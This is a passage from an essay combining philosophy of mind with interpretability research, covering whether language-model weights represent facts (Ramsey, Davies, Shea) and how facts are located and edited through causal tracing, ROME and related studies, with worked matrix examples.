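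| Information | Task | In the J-space? | Did the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name the language, or an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Length of the lines | State the length | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the lines | Continue the text and break the line | No | No |

After the swap, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was therefore present during the continuation but did not affect it. The reverse was true of line length, which the model plainly used to break the line in the right place, though no number appeared in the lens. When the model was asked about the length, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

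While the model is breaking lines, the count looks like one of Stich's subdoxastic states, because it guides behaviour and the model isn't poised to report it. But the count can become accessible, since a question can bring it into the J-space. A log of the J-space would omit the count while the model was using it and include the language while the model wasn't using it. The count is occurrent if "active" means "affecting the output", and the language is occurrent if "active" means "available for report and further reasoning". We need to choose one of these readings, or combine them, before we can use Bartlett's proposal to classify a model's states.

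Recall of facts from the weights doesn't fall neatly on either side. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers, but spared the directions for words the model was about to say. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising a right answer may therefore need less of the J-space than producing one.

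The lens has limits that matter for any thought log. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so a missing word doesn't prove that the concept is absent. Its output is also unordered, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs, let alone whether it believes this. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, suspect in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the figure of 25 is too high because several words may describe one idea. Later analyses by the Anthropic team put the number of coherent ideas at about six. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports in the same collection that he replicated some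 of the findings on an open-weights model.

### An answer without its evidence

Even if a log captured a judgment exactly, it could miss how firmly the model holds it. Suppose that one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. With no prior reason to favour any rate of heads, an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability

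p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Both observers therefore predict heads with probability 0.5, but they are disposed to revise that prediction differently. If the next toss is heads, the first observer's prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second's only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep track of this difference. They call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations that it is worth its weight (which has nothing to do with a network's weights). To measure it, they gave a model evidence with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitted the resulting prediction to

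c + aπ + Sκ

The number a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures the influence of the new tosses, and the weight is m × a/S. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64, which correctly matches the number of earlier tosses.

The researchers presented the same evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary, such as "48 heads in 64 tosses". The two should have the same weight. In nine open-weight models, 64 tosses had the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when presented as a record and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. In six models that they ran themselves, the researchers also took cases where the record and the summary produced almost the same estimate and added the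 same 16 tosses to both. In five of these models, one estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other, and which one moved further depended on the model.

Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the rate afresh from the text they attend to each time they answer, instead of keeping a count of their evidence. The belief is then only as firm as this rereading makes it. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B processed a record of 64 tosses, and then the first 48 were hidden from the positions after the record. The model had processed the last 16 with the others in view, so their activations could have carried a running total forward. But it kept only about a third of the belief's content and 29 per cent of its weight. When other models reasoned in writing and wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written count even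 when the model had miscounted.

Steering gave further support. Li and colleagues added to the activations a direction that made a model answer as if it had seen more heads. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of this effect remained in one 8-billion-parameter model and 24 per cent in another, compared with about 42 per cent of an ordinary belief formed from a record of tosses. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the effect. The steered judgment was present in the models' activations, but nothing in the text supported it when new evidence came in. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief lasted about as well as an ordinary one. Most of that model's layers carry a recurrent state forward instead of attending to earlier positions, which might explain the difference, but the researchers had no comparable model without such layers to test this.

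For beliefs that come from the prompt, these results are evidence against locating the standing belief in the weights alone. The weights determine how the model processes the text, but the text supplies much of what determines how a belief responds to new evidence. The same line in a thought log, "heads, credence 0.55", could describe a judgment based on a long record of evidence or one that a researcher had just written into the activations.

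The experiments used coin tosses, and the evidence about where the weight is located is mostly behavioural. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms of the evidence a weight near 64, though it is unclear from their replies whether they calculated the total in a hidden reasoning step. Li and colleagues did not test facts a model learns in training, where there is no text to reread. They suggest fine-tuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, then checking whether contrary evidence changes both predictions at the same rate.

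## Whether connection weights do the job of a representation

A model cannot reread the text from which it learned a fact in training, so whatever retains the fact between questions must be in the weights. On Spitzer's account, that is enough for the weights to represent the fact tacitly. The philosopher William Ramsey disagrees, and thinks researchers still call weights representations out of habit. If he is right, a model that answers wrongly may have nothing in its weights that represents the right answer, which makes it harder to accuse the model of lying.

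### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argues that anyone who claims that part of a system is a representation has to explain how that part works as one. He calls this the job description challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it pumps, explains only that it absorbs a chemical, as a sponge would. The biologist has not shown that the structure is a pump. Similarly, if a theory explains its supposed representations only in terms of what a switch or a valve could do, it contains no representations, whatever its parts are called.

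Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, finds three conditions in Ramsey's challenge. A state must have content that doesn't depend on someone interpreting it. It must interact causally with other states. Its content must matter to how the system works, or to the best explanation of how it works. Ramsey's arguments rely mostly on the third condition.

Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish having content from working as a representation. The needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it works as a representation because a walker uses it to find the way. Someone could understand the magnetism without knowing what a compass is for. For a language model, the origin of the content is easier to explain, since the weights that produce the answer "Paris" come from training on texts that name Paris as the capital of France. But no one inside the network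 uses the weights as the walker uses the needle, so a theory has to identify something that uses them without being a mind itself.

Loose definitions of representation avoid the problem, but they count too many things as representations. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behavior depends on Y. Ramsey objects that how he digests a cold beer depends on what he has already eaten, so by this definition the beer designates his earlier food.

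Ramsey thinks that a mindless system can use representations. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) describes two cars that Ramsey imagines. One has two rods on its front bumper, and when a wall pushes a rod in, a mechanism steers the car away. The other has a rudder that runs in a groove with the same shape as the track, and the rudder turns the wheels. Both cars get round bends in the track, but Ramsey counts only the groove as a representation, because it stands in for the track, whereas the rods only transmit the push from the wall.

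### The argument against tacit representation

In *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), a later chapter of the book, Ramsey turns to theories that link a system's dispositions with information it represents "tacitly". These theories became more prominent with neural networks. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory may call part of a system a representation only if the part's standing for something helps to explain how the system works.
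2. Theories of tacit representation call a network's weights representations because the weights dispose it to give the right outputs.
3. Having a disposition is not a way of standing for something. If it were, nearly everything would represent, since nearly everything has dispositions.
4. Nothing else about the weights makes them representations. All the facts share the same weights, so no part stands for one fact, and we can explain what the weights do just as well by talking about dispositions.
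5. So the weights do not represent what the network has learned.

Premise 1 depends on what we recognise as a representation, which Ramsey admits is a judgment call. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez think the standard is so strict that his own favoured cases fail it. They imagine a map cut into squares and put back together in the wrong order. A spy who knows how the squares were rearranged can still use it, although it no longer matches the terrain in any direct way. They conclude that a map can guide only through a practice of using maps, which requires minds. If so, the groove fails the test along with the weights, and the failure doesn't count against weights in particular. But the practice may explain only why we call something a map. The groove steers the car whether or not anyone has ever read a map, so the match between groove and track helps explain the steering without a user who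 has a mind.

Premise 2 is true of only some theories. Spitzer also appeals to the structure's function, and Martin Davies appeals to the causes behind the behaviour, so neither settles the matter by looking at outputs alone.

Premise 3 is hard to reject as it stands. Glass is disposed to break, and nobody thinks it represents breaking. Defenders of tacit representation therefore add a further condition, usually about the disposition's history. Training gave the weights their values because those values produced good predictions, whereas nobody shaped glass to break. Sprevak reports Ramsey's counterexample to a similar condition for detectors. Gunmakers fit a firing pin because it reliably connects the trigger with the discharge, but the pin doesn't represent the trigger.

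One might object that weights, unlike a firing pin, can be mistaken and not just broken. If the training texts often gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model could learn that error. Ramsey himself treats the possibility of error as part of representing. But he could say that the error lies in the false sentence the model produces, and that the weights are disposed to produce it. He still has reason to resist a looser standard for representation. In *Must cognition be representational?* (2017), he warns that defining cognition in terms of representation encourages empty conceptions of representation and turns an empirical claim about the mind into a matter of definition.

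In his review of Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered*, Grush (2008) accepts much of Ramsey's analysis but not his way of sorting systems. Ramsey discusses tacit representation mainly in connection with neural networks, and internal models mainly in connection with conventional programs. Grush points out that each occurs in both kinds of system. Dennett's calculator represents tacitly but is not a neural network, and some systems unlike conventional programs use internal models. So even if tacit representation fails the challenge, a neural network may still have representations, and to find out we have to examine what each of its structures does.

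### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

The claim in premise 4 that facts share their weights goes back to "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990), which Ramsey wrote with Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon. They held that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items that can act separately. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the weekend at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. On this view, there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one belief, the other or both.

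Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". Each proposition was encoded as a pattern of activity on the input units. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained a second network of the same size on the same propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout.

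Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that in a network trained to judge sentences such as "dogs have fur", no weight or group of weights encodes only that dogs have fur, so it makes no sense to ask whether that item or another caused a particular output. They added that countless sets of weights would give the right verdict on this sentence, and that these sets have nothing in common that a theory stated in terms of weights could pick out. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology assumes. They denied that activation patterns could take the place of beliefs, because beliefs last and activation patterns don't. They also denied that a belief is a disposition to produce an activation pattern, because such dispositions are not separate causes.

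We can test both lessons on the two-fact matrix. Adding Japan and Tokyo to a matrix that held only France and Paris changed all four numbers, just as the weights differed between the two networks, yet France scores 1.0 for Paris before and after. The two matrices do have something in common. If a and b are the two numbers in the first column, France scores 1.0 for Paris exactly when

0.8a + 0.6b = 1

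With only France stored, a and b are 0.8 and 0.6, and the sum 0.8a + 0.6b is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With both pairs stored, a and b are 1.16 and 0.12, and the sum is 0.928 + 0.072, which is also 1. The matrices that store this fact at this strength therefore all meet the same simple condition, though nobody would discover it by comparing them number by number. In a network with hidden units, the equivalent condition would be far more complicated, and there may be no useful way to state it. Still, two networks that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even when they train on the same examples, so different weights are only weak evidence that the networks share nothing.

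We can also use the matrix to answer the question about Clouseau. Suppose we subtract the numbers that one pairing contributed and ask both questions again.

| Pairing subtracted | France: score for Paris | France: score for Tokyo | Japan: score for Paris | Japan: score for Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| France with Paris | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Japan with Tokyo | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

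Removing the pairing of France with Paris stops the matrix from outputting "Paris" for France but leaves its score for Tokyo given Japan unchanged. So that stored pairing caused the correct output for France. The pairing of Japan with Tokyo made that output less likely, since subtracting it raises the probability of Paris from about 60 to about 73 per cent.

Inputs at right angles remove this interference, even when the facts share every number. Suppose France is (0.6, 0.8) and Japan is (0.8, −0.6), with the same cities. Storing both pairings gives rows (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). Each of the four numbers is now the sum of a part from each fact, so the facts share more than they did before. Yet the input for France produces exactly (0.8, 0.6), which is Paris, and subtracting the Japan–Tokyo pairing would not change that output. Superposed storage, in which the same numbers hold many facts,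 prevents us from finding a fact by inspecting single weights, but it doesn't make every stored fact a cause of every answer.

In "Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology" (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel took Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument to assume that when the connections that encode one item are active, every item encoded in the same connections is active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. The matrix with inputs at right angles shows how such a counterexample is possible.

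Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, separates distribution from superposition, which people often confuse. A fact is distributed if it is spread over many weights, and facts are superposed if the same weights hold several of them. If a fact were spread over a thousand weights that held nothing else, it would be distributed, but we could still delete it or tell when the network was using it. Haybron therefore argues that superposition causes any problem there is with explaining a network's behaviour by citing some of the information stored in it. Building on work by Andy Clark, he sketches an account of causation on which such explanations remain informative even when storage is superposed.

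The matrix example supports him, but the matrix has separate facts only relative to the inputs it receives and how its outputs are used. We had to know the pairing of Japan with Tokyo before we could subtract it. The original matrix is also the sum of a pairing of (1, 0) with (1.16, 0.12) and a pairing of (0, 1) with (0.48, −0.64), and the four numbers give no reason to prefer one division over the other. We prefer the division into France and Japan because the rest of the system sends in the vectors for those countries and compares the results with the vectors for the cities.

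Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a later step in the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. She argues that even if connectionism doesn't vindicate everyday psychology, it doesn't follow that everyday psychology is false. She points out that physics has no category for tables and chairs, but we still accept that they exist. On her view, everyday talk of belief commits us to rather little about how the mind works inside, so a network without a separate part for each belief could still have beliefs. Her reply doesn't challenge Ramsey's conclusion about representation, which a dispositionalist could accept while still crediting the model with beliefs.

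### Weights that mirror the world

Ramsey accepts maps and models as representations, so one way to answer premise 4 is to show that weights resemble what they are about. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez do this with Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's proposal that the vehicles of content in a simple network are its fan-ins. A fan-in is the list of weights on the connections into one hidden unit, which is one row of the weight matrix. Ramsey had wondered how truly different contents could belong to exactly the same set of weights. If the vehicles are fan-ins, each consists of different weights, and the weights as a whole can mirror the structure of the domain the network has learned.

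Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network (1986) is a good case for this view. He trained it on facts about two families, such as who was whose uncle, and it could then answer correctly about some relationships that were not in its training data. Some of its hidden units came to distinguish features such as a person's generation, which was not given in any input. The incoming weights of those units plausibly mirror something about the families.

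The proposal is less successful at identifying a vehicle for a single fact. In the two-fact matrix, the rows are the fan-ins, and each row holds part of Paris and part of Tokyo, so we need both rows to recover Paris. Dividing the matrix into rows therefore gives separate vehicles, but not one for each fact. Fan-ins also look more promising where facts follow a pattern, as family relationships do, than where they are arbitrary, like the names of capital cities.

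The account in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) fits better. On this account, a system represents by exploiting a relation between its internal states and the world to do what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. The relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which a relation among the internal states mirrors a relation among things outside. Because resemblances are easy to find, Shea also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that the correspondence help to explain why the system succeeds. His example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to choose a route before it sets off.

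On Shea's account, we should look in the matrix for a relation between activation vectors, which is that multiplying one vector by the matrix produces another. This relation holds, with some interference, between the vectors for France and Paris and between those for Japan and Tokyo, so it mirrors the relation between a country and its capital. The vectors represent the countries and cities, as the cells in the rat's brain represent places, and the weights relate them. So although no weight means "Paris", the weights carry the information that Paris is France's capital as a link between two representations.

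It is less clear which relation a language model exploits. Training rewards predicting text, and a correspondence between the weights and what people write about France explains success at that task just as well as a correspondence between the weights and France itself. The two can't be told apart where most texts are right, but when a model repeats a common mistake, its weights correspond to the texts and not to the world on that point.

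Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations, once clearly defined, are no different from the detectors that Ramsey rejects as representations, and that even plants contain them. We might still accept them as representations, but not as distinctively mental ones. On that view, weights that pass the test of structural correspondence could represent facts without bringing the model much closer to having beliefs.

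### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

In a 1990 paper on connectionist networks, Martin Davies asked what would entitle us to attribute knowledge of a rule to a system that doesn't explicitly represent it. Behaving as the rule prescribes isn't enough. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Quine had raised the same difficulty for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar, since many grammars could fit what speakers say.

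Davies holds that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its internal causes match the rule, and he states three conditions. Budding explains them with a small network that reads prompts about tourist attractions and answers "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs mean something. Prompts and city names clearly do.

*Causal systematicity* requires that inputs related in meaning lead to their outputs through a common cause. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism, and prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could answer just as well, but it would have no tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. We can tell the two networks apart by changing the mechanism behind one answer about the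 Eiffel Tower. In the systematic network, the other answers about the tower change too, while in the memorising network they stay the same.

*Syntactic structure* requires that the related inputs share a property that both marks them as related and determines how the network processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to a physical feature of the input, such as a unit that is active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and not to grammar. Without such a feature, nothing would ensure that the related inputs go through the same mechanism.

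Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. A symbol in a conventional program is the same wherever it occurs, but such a network may represent coffee by somewhat different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The inputs about coffee then have no single feature in common, so nothing guarantees a common cause.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Transformers give similar inputs similar vectors, and she argues that this similarity can be enough where Davies required an identical feature. She finds evidence of causal systematicity in experiments that edit single facts. When researchers changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower, the change generally carried over to paraphrases and left most other facts alone. She calls the evidence preliminary, because the edits sometimes miss paraphrases or affect unrelated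 facts, and because a common cause might be spread over several layers. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

Her argument about similar vectors relies on the embedding layer, which is the wrong place to look. Vectors are still generic at that stage, so "coffee" starts out with an identical feature in both of Davies's phrases. The embedding layer can't link "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark that opened for the 1889 World's Fair" as referring to the same thing. If descriptions like these reach a common cause, the later layers must have brought them together. The editing evidence is more directly relevant, but an edit that affects many paraphrases shows only that they pass through a common point where a change can reach them all, not that the original fact was stored there.

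Budding also notes that "tacit" can describe either our difficulty in finding a rule or the form the rule takes in the system. Suppose researchers located the part of a network that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and could describe what it does. The network's knowledge of agreement would be tacit in the first sense, because finding it took special tools, but explicit in the second. Some disagreements about whether networks have tacit knowledge are about which sense to use.

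The two-fact matrix passes Budding's version of the test. Suppose the input for "the French Republic" is (0.96, 0.28), which is close to France's (1, 0). The matrix then gives Paris a score of 0.96 and Tokyo 0.80, so it answers correctly for a wording it never stored. If we subtract the pairing of France with Paris, the score for Paris drops to zero for both wordings, while Japan still scores 1.0 for Tokyo. That one pairing was therefore the common cause of both answers about France. By this standard, four numbers that jointly store two facts can contain tacit knowledge of each.

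### What reads the weights?

A common cause can satisfy Davies's conditions without anything reading the weights. Meeting Ramsey's challenge does require something like a reader, because a representation has to stand for something as part of how the system works. Several parts of a language model could fill this role.

The software that runs the model uses the weights only as numbers, and it would multiply random ones in the same way. The training algorithm also uses the weights, adjusting them to reduce errors, but it plays no part once training is over. A researcher who edits a fact may treat certain weights as standing for it, but the researcher is outside the system. The remaining candidate for using the weights as representations is the rest of the network. Earlier layers produce the vector that a weight matrix multiplies, and later layers use the resulting vector.

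Later layers receive only the matrix's output and have no access to its weights. This doesn't rule out the weights being representations, because computer memory works in much the same way. A processor sends an address to the memory and receives a copy of the number stored there, and we don't doubt that the memory held a representation before the copy arrived. When the matrix's input vectors are at right angles to one another, the vector for France acts as the address and the exact vector for Paris comes out. But a memory cell already contains the pattern it delivers, whereas the matrix doesn't contain the vector for Paris and produces it only when the vector for France goes in.

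Ramsey would ask what we gain by adding that the weights stand for the fact about France, since the multiplication alone explains why France produces (1.16, 0.12). Sprevak suggests a different kind of explanation, arguing that we call cells in the visual cortex representations of edges because this explains why an animal's inferences from their activity succeed in the world. Similarly, we might explain a model's correct answers by the match between its stored pairings and the real capitals. But Ramsey could explain a single correct answer without mentioning representation, by noting that the network is disposed to answer "Paris" and that Paris is the capital.

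Ramsey's alternative becomes less attractive when one stored item has many uses. Suppose a model uses the same pairing to name the capital, to plan a train journey to the French government's offices and to notice a mistake in a user's essay. We could list a separate disposition for each task, but the list wouldn't explain why all three change together when the pairing changes. We can explain this by saying that the pairing represents the fact that Paris is the capital, since each task depends on that fact. The two-fact matrix has only one use, so Ramsey is right that calling it a disposition leaves nothing out, even though it passes Budding's test. For a language model, the answer depends on how widely changing one stored fact affects the model's behaviour. An edit that changed only the wording of an answer would support Ramsey, while one that also changed the model's plans and inferences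 would be evidence that the weights do the job of a representation.

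## Finding and changing single facts in the weights

A fact may have a vehicle in the weights even if nobody can find it by inspecting individual numbers. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for such vehicles by experiment, and three tests help to compare their results. A fact passes the location test if researchers can identify the part of the network responsible for it, the isolation test if they can change it without changing other facts, and the consequence test if whatever follows from the fact changes too. A database entry would easily pass the first two, but it would pass the third only if another program reasoned with its contents.

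### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The search has concentrated on the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Leaving out minor terms, a block turns its input vector x into

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are the two weight matrices and f is the nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted each row of K as a key, which is a pattern that x can match, and the corresponding row of V as a value, which is a vector that the block adds when the key matches. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the strength of its match.

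They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For a random sample of 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that matched each key best and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to passages ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, and keys in the upper layers more often matched topics.

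The researchers then converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the one that followed the key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, against 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. In layers 1 to 10 the rate was close to zero, possibly because those layers use a different format, for which this conversion doesn't work.

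The results show that feed-forward blocks store associations, but not that any key holds a particular fact. A key that responds to passages about television shows, for example, detects a kind of text rather than a fact about a show. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. The layer's prediction therefore usually came from a combination of values, as it does when several pairings share a matrix. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the blocks with sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries of directions that researchers train separately, and finds the blocks nearly as interpretable.

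### Tracing a fact through a forward pass

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used a method called causal tracing to look for single facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. For example, the model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers ran the model on the prompt three times. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model stop answering correctly. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation vector to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector must have carried information the answer depended on.

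Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what a feed-forward block added at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring what attention added there recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model predicts the next word.

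But causal tracing restores activations, so it locates where information about Seattle appears in a forward pass. That information could have come from the weights of the block that wrote it or from weights in earlier layers. To connect the fact with particular weights, the researchers had to change those weights.

### Rewriting one association

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second matrix of one feed-forward block as a linear associative memory like the two-fact matrix. The key k is the vector that reaches this matrix at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name. The new value v is a vector that makes the model predict the desired answer when the block outputs it, and the researchers find it by optimisation. They then replace the matrix W with

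W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current output. C is the sum of the outer products of each stored key with itself, and C⁻¹k is k adjusted to overlap as little as possible with the other keys.

We can use the formula to move the capital of France to Tokyo in the two-fact matrix. The current output for France is (1.16, 0.12) and the vector for Tokyo is (0.6, −0.8), so the difference is (−0.56, −0.92). With France and Japan as the stored keys, C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which makes C⁻¹k equal to (1, −0.75). The denominator is 1. The edit therefore adds the rows (−0.56, 0.42) and (−0.92, 0.69), and the new matrix is

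row 1: (0.60, 0.90)
row 2: (−0.80, 0.05)

France now produces exactly the vector for Tokyo. Japan still produces (1.08, −0.44), although all four numbers in the matrix have changed. Its output stays the same because the dot product of the adjusted key and Japan's vector is 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. A language model has far too many keys for an edit to leave every other association unchanged, so the formula keeps the disturbance as small as it can. The researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text.

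The change is called rank-one because it is a single outer product, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, here (1, −0.75). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can reveal which layer someone has edited. The matrix that the edit added is the edited fact's vehicle in the weights, and we can describe it exactly, but this doesn't imply that the fact it replaced also had a vehicle.

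CounterFact is a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", compiled to evaluate ROME. The evaluation compares the probabilities of the new and old answers on the edited prompt, on paraphrases of it, and on prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. The table gives the percentage of cases in GPT-2 XL in which the intended answer was more probable.

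| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Changing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. By these measures, ROME comes close to passing the isolation test. The measures are lenient, though, because the new answer only has to rank above the old one and may not be the model's first choice. ROME's developers presented it as a tool for understanding how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Its edits also worked in only one direction, so changing a fact stated from subject to object did not change the reverse statement.

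### Edits succeed where the fact was not found

The developers took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that causal tracing had found the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For many of these facts, causal tracing pointed to layers outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9. The researchers applied ROME at various layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

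Tracing results barely predicted where edits would succeed. If editing works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, edits should succeed best where tracing finds the most information. But at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. Tracing alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

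These numbers are limited because tracing had little variation to explain. ROME achieved an average of 99 per cent of the possible rise at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer may explain so much mainly because edits to the last layer fail. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer out of a noisy subject, using four editing methods. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 per cent.

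Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute without changing those layers' weights. Such an edit passes the isolation test but tells us almost nothing about where the original fact was stored. The original may even remain in the weights, so an edit meant to remove dangerous knowledge might leave it there.

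Causal tracing may still be accurate for activations. According to Hase and colleagues, it shows where a forward pass carries information about the answer, which need not be where editing the weights would change that answer.

### From the subject's name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) responded to this puzzle by studying how models recall facts. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They blocked attention between chosen positions over a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

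Information reached the last position in two stages, first from the words for the relation, "is owned by", and then from the subject. Blocking attention to the relation words in the earlier critical layers reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject in somewhat later layers reduced it by up to 60 per cent.

Before that second stage, the vector at the end of the subject's name already held a lot of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues translated this vector into words with the step that normally turns the final vector into predictions. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 words at this position appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten early feed-forward blocks cut that share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling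 attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

The last position then had to extract one of the many attributes. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the word that attention most strongly promoted at some layer was the model's eventual answer. The feed-forward blocks did this in 31.3 per cent. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word. Some of the link between subject and answer may be in the attention weights. Among the cases in which attention extracted the answer, an attention head's weights mapped a token of the subject to the answer in 30.2 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent for GPT-J.

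The link between Beats Music and Apple may depend on several early feed-forward blocks and on much later attention heads, which helps explain why the search for one responsible layer had mixed results. Recall passes the location test only if we count a pathway through many layers as a "part". The evidence for this pathway is also limited, because translating a vector from the middle of the network into words is only approximate, and information can move between positions before researchers block the connection.

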